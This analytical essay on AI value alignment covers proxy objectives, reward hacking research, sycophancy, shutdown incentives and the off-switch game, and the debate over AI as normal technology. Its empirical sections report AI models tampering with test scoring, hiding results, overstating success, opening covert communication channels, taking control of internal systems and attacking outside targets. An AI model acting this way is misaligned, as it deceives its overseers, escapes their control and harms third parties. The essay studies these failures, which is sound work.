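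Both kinds of model suggest that limiting optimisation can help. In the content feed, the best policy is to stop when the proxy reaches 10. Cross and colleagues favour another approach, a *quantiliser*, which picks from the top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best one. However, a limit works only if the proxy is fairly accurate for ordinary behaviour.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates how optimising a proxy affects the true reward in an example with five possible outputs. One proxy overrates outputs that are rare and poor. Strongly optimising it raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while a method that limits how much the system's behaviour can change ends at 0.60. Another proxy overrates an output that is already common. The limited method also fails with this proxy, and at one setting it earns a true reward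 of 0.04 with a proxy score of 0.87.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A simplified objective would be safer if people could optimise it without having to know when to stop. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines a proxy as *hackable* if the proxy ranks one policy, or rule for behaviour, above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

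Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because any choice of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone, worth 1 to the owner, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

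This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with a probability of one half and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives them 0.5 and 0, while the owner would give them 0.5 and 1, so the two rankings are reversed. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are possible, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie on flat surfaces. If the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward are not parallel, they cross, and the two rewards rank some policies near the crossing in opposite orders.

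With a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy neither ranks all policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does, although it may not be a simplification of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the proof, which fails if the policies differ along only a single line. It also extends the idea to machines with the right objective but a wrong model of the world. With a large enough set of policies, such a machine will almost always rank some pair in the wrong order.

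Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Skalse and colleagues don't need to assume that resources are scarce, but their conclusion is weaker. They call a proxy hackable if it reverses the true order of a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or no machine would ever adopt either policy. Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition of a misaligned goal has the same weakness. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. For instance, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. The proxy would rank this below washing the dishes, reversing the true order. But nobody expects a robot to discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

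*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of hacking: the proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and optimising the proxy must produce a worse result than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback can rule out hacking in this sense. This is probably the more useful guarantee for most users, although it ensures only that they won't end up worse off than under the reference policy.

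### Objectives fixed in advance

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, the robot's objective never changes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information such an objective would need to be safe. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes and a machine that is very good at achieving them.

One example is a software agent that manages an energy grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep its code passing. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could close this loophole once they knew about it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

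Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information the objective must contain about what the designer wants. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, divided by p, the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain a million times as much information, because most of the safe outcomes on any list will be unattainable and the agent will need alternatives.

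The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are much more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike others. A second version of the theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the agent would still need a prohibitive amount of information, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may learn general patterns that connect very different outcomes, a case the theorem does not cover.

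They also prove that, under a mild condition, optimising some proxy to a limited degree does better than acting without any information, however little the designer can supply. They leave open whether people could avoid catastrophe by updating the objective as the machine works.

### Correcting the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had studied such updates, along with a simpler remedy in which the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current value. A suitable proxy then rises only when true utility does. But in the content feed, a system that followed this rule could not improve anything. Holding C and D at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of resources, and A = B = 1 is already the best use of the remaining two. If the feed had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with resources to spare, the same system could have reached (5, 5, 5, 5) and raised utility from 12 to 20. The rule also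 requires the robot to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

In the other remedy, the human checks the world at regular intervals and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This alone guarantees very little, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy before the next check. The human can rule out a loss only by switching the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never wastes resources and takes them from omitted attributes only to benefit the proxy.

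The human should then choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the extra utility each brings per unit of resources. In the content feed, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D, so A + B is the right proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close to the current state, any rise in a proxy chosen this way also raises true utility. When all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1 and the human should stop.

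In other cases, this process can stop before it reaches the best state. Combining the two remedies solves this problem. The human puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the others constant. From (1, 1, 7, 7), for example, the system could first trade C for A to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18, and then trade D for B to reach (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20.

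The updates work only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and does not prevent them from changing its objective. Wiener's 1960 warning included similar conditions, which the usual definition of the alignment problem leaves out. People must also be able to tell how much each attribute currently matters, including those they left out of the proxy. The designers of the feed left out community well-being because it was hard to measure, but they would still have to notice when it had fallen too far.

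## Gaps observed in AI systems

A boat-racing video game provides an early example of a system that met its specified objective but not the intended purpose. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and researchers at OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how their agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the course, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured a similar gap for learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. As optimisation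 continued, the smaller models' scores for the answers kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

More ratings help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the improvement by only about 41%. Real raters may also approve of answers that are bad for them, but neither experiment could measure this because a model supplied the "true" scores in both.

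### Approval as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made GPT-4o too agreeable, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company wanted helpful answers that followed its published rules for model behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. But it trained the model using several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

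OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the answers. The episode shows that sycophancy can pass ordinary checks, but OpenAI gave no figure for how often it occurred.

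In a later, mostly comic case, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, adds that OpenAI then trained new models on some of the resulting answers, which spread the habit.

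### Tests that a model can cheat

Most measurements come from programming, where automatic tests supply the score. In 2025, the research organisation METR asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. METR wanted faster code, but the score depended on the running time that the test recorded. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (the developer's report on how it tested the models), o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by interfering with the timing. Across all of METR's tasks, o3 attempted this kind of tampering only about 1% of the time, so a low average can hide a high rate on particular tasks.

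*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easier to count by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. In a simple illustration, a model has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the tests requires the function to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the written description when it conflicted with the tests, and not to change the tests, so any pass was a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks adapted from large software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set adapted from short, self-contained problems.

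Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions. In the loosest version they asked the model to pass all the tests, and in the strictest they told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives comparable figures for impossible tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Tasks | Model | Cheating with a looser instruction or none | Cheating with a stricter instruction |
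|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| ImpossibleBench, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| ImpossibleBench, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| ImpossibleBench, large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, impossible computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
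| Anthropic, impossible computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

A stricter instruction almost eliminated cheating in one case but coincided with more cheating in another. On the large projects, Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let the model end the task by asking for human help. This reduced the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

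These tasks do not fit neatly into the usual definition of the alignment problem. If the specified objective is the instruction, it matches what the researchers want, and the model disregards it. If the specified objective is to pass the tests, it differs from what the researchers want, but they have already told the model so in the instruction. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded these models for passing tests so often that they learned to aim for passing even when told otherwise.

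Impossible tasks also exaggerate how often a user would encounter cheating, since most real tasks have an honest solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems, with the test files left where the agents could read and edit them. On the 145 problems with fair tests, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each cheated 0.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1%. The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. Codex cheated on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few to compare the agents, but all three cheated far more often when an honest solution might fail the tests.

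The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. On the fair problems, Claude Code often wrote a rule of thumb that worked for some inputs but could not solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues counted these answers separately because they might be honest attempts that fell short. Counting them as cheating would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

Cheating can be common even when an honest solution exists. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents build predictive models from data with planted flaws, such as near-identical examples in both the training and test data. The agents are supposed to produce a model that works on new data, but they can score well by exploiting the overlap. AI judges classified 57.1% of the submissions they reviewed as reward hacking. Prompting the agents to produce valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

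Because the tasks differ so much, no single figure describes how often a model cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cheating rates ranged from 0% for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### How training encourages cheating

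A model that cheats successfully during training earns a higher reward, so training makes it more likely to cheat again. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked this process in small Qwen models by recording their true reward alongside the reward they trained on. In two models, cheating began when the true reward stopped rising, and in two others it began when the true reward fell. The timing does not show whether the models started cheating because they had stopped improving or stopped improving because cheating earned more reward.

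Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined whose wishes o3 follows. The researchers trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew as training progressed. This result supports the claim that training can give a model an objective close to "score well" more directly than a cheating rate does.

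Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model, Hacker-Opus, to reward hack. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they note that the model they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and so they consider reward hacking a "pretty plausible culprit" for the misalignment behind recent security incidents. If they are right, small cheats in training can have much larger effects elsewhere, as happened with the models that began to misbehave after training on insecure code.

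Even training a model on discussions of cheating may affect its behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but did not demonstrate it. The models then reward hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

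### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models cheated less. Cursor, which makes programming tools, found that cheating increased with capability for most models, but not for OpenAI's GPT series.

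Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A model gains little by cheating on a problem it can solve, so on any fixed set of problems a better model may look more honest because it needs to cheat less. Gabor and colleagues therefore say that the decline they saw may only mean that cheating has moved to harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on twenty tasks, found that more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. Rogero reports results from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* in which some models that were honest on standard tasks cheated on harder versions. But difficulty can also reduce cheating. *Countdown-Code* found lower rates on a harder set of programming problems, probably because the cheats were harder to carry out.

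Whether Claude Opus 4.8 appears to reward hack can depend on the test. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models, including Opus 4.8, no longer have the reward hacking problems that users reported earlier. But when Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at realistic software problems, the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A test designed to detect tampering may miss a model that looks up the answer.

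There is stronger evidence that cheating becomes more elaborate as models improve. The boat found its lagoon by trial and error. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published benchmark it was taking, then located the answers online and decoded them. It succeeded twice and failed in sixteen other attempts.

### Whether models recognise the departure

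A system can fail to serve the purpose of its task even when nothing suggests that it represents that purpose. Rogero gives the example of programs that researchers trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans, without giving them any information about what a diagnosis is for. The programs learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher rates of pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

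Language models are told the purpose of a task in words, and there is good evidence that they often recognise when it conflicts with the objective being scored. In *ImpossibleBench*, some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated much less when they could ask for help, which suggests that they could often recognise that something was wrong with the task. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a set of independent tests on five models, o3 cheated the most, often despite an instruction not to.

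Some models have also hidden what they did. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes a case from METR's 2026 tests in which an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem. The agent then widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look "implausibly tight". This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task.

Still, a model may recognise that a method is unusual and conclude that it is allowed. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found explicit reasoning about the exploit in 72% of cases, according to Rogero, and took this as a sign that models often present exploits to themselves as legitimate problem-solving. Many agents in *BAITBENCH* may not have noticed that their data was flawed, which happens to human analysts too. A high rate of reward hacking therefore does not show that models often disobey knowingly.

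### Nuisance and danger

Much of the harm so far has been minor. Goblins annoy people, and a model that cheats on a benchmark mainly misleads whoever reads the score. Misleading scores can still matter, because developers use them to decide whether a model is safe to release. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set of software tasks, and decided that the results were not a robust measure of the model's abilities.

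Such gaps can do more harm in real work. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined transcripts of people using coding agents and found high rates of two faults, overstating success and weakening the checks on the agent's work. It found flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts. Sycophancy can also do harm, since many people ask chatbots for personal advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the 2025 update raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

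The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims. According to Rogero, the models were apparently trying to cheat on the tests they had been assigned. This is the same kind of failure as the boat's, except that the boat could not leave the game. The harm depends heavily on what a system can access and how capable it is, so cheating that is harmless in a closed test may be dangerous on an open network.

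Such cases are a small share of what models do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that the models were trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal. That rate could still mean up to a hundred such actions per million completions, and it includes only actions that monitoring detected.

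METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these models could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change within months. It also admitted that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its non-public information, and that the report left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central.

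### The record of fixes

One objection is that developers notice and fix these failures, as they do other software faults, and the 2025 sycophancy episode supports it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let such problems block a launch. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Newer Claude models also cheat less on several benchmarks, which suggests that changes in training can help.

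Other fixes have had drawbacks or have not lasted. Zhong and colleagues reduced successful cheating almost to zero by hiding the tests, but this also made the models worse at honest tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests preserved their performance but left other ways to cheat. When Qwen's developers blocked some commands that agents used to look up solutions, the agents tried other commands.

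The clearest counterexample comes from the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Rogero reports that for over two months, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software system to exchange messages, and later took administrative control of it. The company learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked their access, repaired the weaknesses it found and continued training the models, which had already learned to look for more. Days later, they found another way to communicate through the system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet.

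Changing what a model learns from cheating may work better than closing loopholes one at a time. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that a particular cheat is acceptable. They hope it will associate the cheat with that permission and not develop a general habit of cheating. Anthropic's researchers cite work in which this method reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. They also report that effective prompts are difficult to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

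Developers themselves are cautious about their models' alignment. After its models made unauthorised cyberattacks, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It added new tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and Qi and colleagues agree. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

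Outside critics have also questioned claims of rapid improvement. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* doubts that OpenAI could have corrected the serious reward hacking of GPT-5.6 Sol in the two months or less before it released GPT-6 Astra. In the simulated exercises described earlier, Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol did, which gives this doubt some support, though Astra may have done so because it had concluded that they were not real.

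Fixing a failure depends on someone noticing it, which is harder when the work is complicated. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to review transcripts from *ImpossibleBench* in which a model had cheated. The reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on large software projects.

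## The argument that the problem is central to safety

Most alignment failures so far have been nuisances, and developers have fixed many of them. The claim that value alignment is a central safety problem therefore depends mainly on what similar failures would do in more capable systems with more power. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) write that the problem "stands out" even among the topics that have received the most serious attention. They describe it as two tasks: aligning AI systems with human values and keeping the technology under human control. Control is important to the argument because people can usually recover from a bad objective if they can still change it.

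### Four premises and three meanings of "central"

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot write down everything they care about, so any objective they give a machine will be incomplete.
2. A machine that strongly optimises an incomplete objective will damage what the objective leaves out.
3. A capable machine with the wrong objective will be hard to correct.
4. People will build such machines, which will end up with a great deal of power.

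The first two premises hold only with qualifications. People do leave things out of an objective, although language models can now fill many of the gaps when asked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the damage can be unlimited, but only if the omitted things can fall far enough. Both premises could also be true of a machine that does some harm and that its owner switches off soon afterwards. For a catastrophe, the machine has to keep going after people object and control enough for that to matter.

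People who call the problem "central" may mean that its consequences would be the gravest, that researchers and governments should work on it first, or that nobody can solve the other safety problems without solving it. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A burst dam would do a town more harm than a house fire, but a town with a sound dam and no fire engine should buy the fire engine first. If all four premises are true, they show that the consequences could be extremely grave. Priority also depends on how soon the danger will arrive and whether more work now would reduce it. The claim that other safety problems depend on this one needs a separate argument.

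### Why most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would share certain subgoals, including staying in operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reasons to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve its abilities and acquire resources. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. Russell included self-preservation and resources in his 2014 statement of the problem, and later gave the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being shut down because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

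Suppose a robot sent for coffee succeeds 90% of the time if it stays on, but there is a 20% chance that someone switches it off before it sets out. Its overall chance of success is 72%. If it can disable its off switch without otherwise affecting the errand, this rises to 90%. The same calculation applies if the errand is to buy stamps. The incentive to disable the switch comes from planning to complete a task that requires the robot to be running, and it does not depend on a fear of death or a programmed survival instinct.

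But the incentive can be weak or absent. If a second robot would fetch the coffee anyway, the first gains nothing by staying on. It also has little or no reason to disable its switch if doing so would take longer than the errand allows, or if its objective counts tampering as a failure. A system that follows habits and does not compare plans may never consider its switch.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that these reasons do not show that a catastrophe would follow. Even if power would help an agent achieve most goals, the agent may not pursue it, or may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. He argues that defenders of the argument have mostly supported the claim that power is useful, then relied on the claim that AI would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. He also doubts that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves to far beyond human ability, partly because good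 ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances. This doubt counts against sudden takeovers more than slower ones, while his objection about pursuing power applies to both. Calculations like the one about coffee cannot be used to answer that objection, because they leave out what the machine would have to give up or risk to gain more power.

Thorstad's critics can find some evidence in how AI models behaved in 2026. OpenAI's models apparently attacked Hugging Face to do well on assigned tests, and they had earlier replaced an unauthorised channel that the company closed. These episodes show that capable systems will sometimes take forbidden steps because those steps are useful, though neither shows a machine trying to survive or to gain lasting power.

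One version of the argument starts from how AI systems are trained rather than from a badly specified objective. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, describes a 2022 argument by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably lead to loss of control unless developers took specific countermeasures. She blames the way current training techniques shape a system, so her concern is closer to a faulty learned objective than to a badly worded request.

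### The off-switch game

If the incentive to resist shutdown comes from pursuing a fixed objective, one remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what the objective is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*, using a small model that builds on their cooperative game with a hidden objective. A robot has a possible action worth U to a human. It can take the action at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it continue or switch it off. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, but it has only a probability distribution over U, while the human knows U.

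Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving its switch alone, even though it already thinks the action is probably good, because the human stops it when it is wrong.

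Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. With a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions, E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), and the expected loss from bad ones, E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0). In the example these are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

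The robot has to treat the human's choice as information. If it regarded the switch as something that goes off at random, waiting would have no advantage. This distinguishes the approach from earlier work on *corrigible* machines, which accept correction. That work at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### When deference fades

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the action is still worth either +10 or −10, the figures change as follows:

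| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an informed human | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will not wait for human approval if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.1. Human error also makes waiting less worthwhile. If the human is equally likely to make the wrong choice whether the action is good or bad, waiting is better only when the human's error rate is below the robot's own probability of being wrong. A robot that is 60% sure therefore tolerates an error rate of up to 40%, while one that is 99% sure tolerates only 1%. A machine that learns what people want will become more certain over time and so have less reason to accept correction.

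A machine should sometimes ignore human orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A machine does no harm by ignoring a mistaken order when it is right, but the danger is that it may be certain but wrong. Suppose the true probability that an action is good is 0.6, but the robot estimates it at 0.99, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5.

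Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since it then could not choose a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty lowers the value a robot produces, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The robot's uncertainty should match how much it knows, so designers still need to find a good prior.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it could learn another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the human's utilities from it. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot's uncertainty is necessary for it to leave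 the switch alone, but may not be sufficient.

The game therefore shows that resistance to correction is not inevitable, which weakens the third premise. It does not show that current models accept correction for the same reason as the machine in the game, because nobody trained them to maximise a human's hidden utility. Asking for permission also does not guarantee that the right person answers. GPT-6 Astra, for example, treated an automated message as authorisation.

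### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against the last two premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that capability has to turn into power. In their view, people who fear superintelligence assume that very capable systems will gain power, and then try to make the values of those systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining dangerous power.

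Part of their case is that adoption is slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

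Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same caution would stop a machine with a dangerously literal objective. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Businesses also have their own reasons to avoid unsafe products. Narayanan and Kapoor note that among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

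Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that control requires a machine with the right values or a human who approves every action. Engineers can audit systems, monitor them, limit their access to what a task requires, make their actions reversible and add circuit breakers that stop them automatically. They consider deceptive behaviour a serious engineering problem, but one that developers can work on with AI's help. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

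Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research may reveal whether it is. They put it in the same class as the asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation would not tell us how the future will unfold.

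*AI as Normal Technology* excludes military AI from its argument and does not try to predict what will happen after the period it describes. The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that the original was not meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

### Replies from recent evidence

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that people can set "speculative" risks aside. Events since 2025 give the critics some support.

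The argument about adoption depends on a system having only the access people choose to give it. OpenAI's models were still in training when they took control of an internal software system and later reached the internet. No customer had adopted them yet, so customers' caution could not have helped. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test of how dangerous it was. If testing can itself cause harm, developers cannot rely on it to catch every dangerous system before it can do damage.

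Companies also do not always withdraw a system that games its objective. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market despite the high rate of cheating that METR found. The paperclip robot would be easy to withdraw because it is useless as well as dangerous. But a coding agent that cheats on a few tasks and does the others well is worth paying for, so it can stay in use despite the cheating.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would, in open-ended settings, be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". The 2026 attacks count against this prediction, at least for hacking. They have since conceded, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. This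 concession reaches further than they intended, because a machine that carries out an attack nobody ordered does not have to wait for adoption either.

Much of their case still holds. Limiting a system's access, as they recommend, would probably have prevented Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders, since the testers had chosen to leave it online. OpenAI regained control of its internal system, and METR judged in early 2026 that rogue deployments would not yet be hard to shut down. The evidence so far shows that people can lose control of a system, but not that they were unable to regain it.

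The asteroid comparison does not justify giving misalignment a low priority. Astronomers responded to an estimated 2% risk, which might have been zero, by measuring it as carefully as they could. If research can settle whether catastrophic misalignment is possible, that is a reason to do it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, since they mainly object to drastic policies based on a risk that nobody has established.

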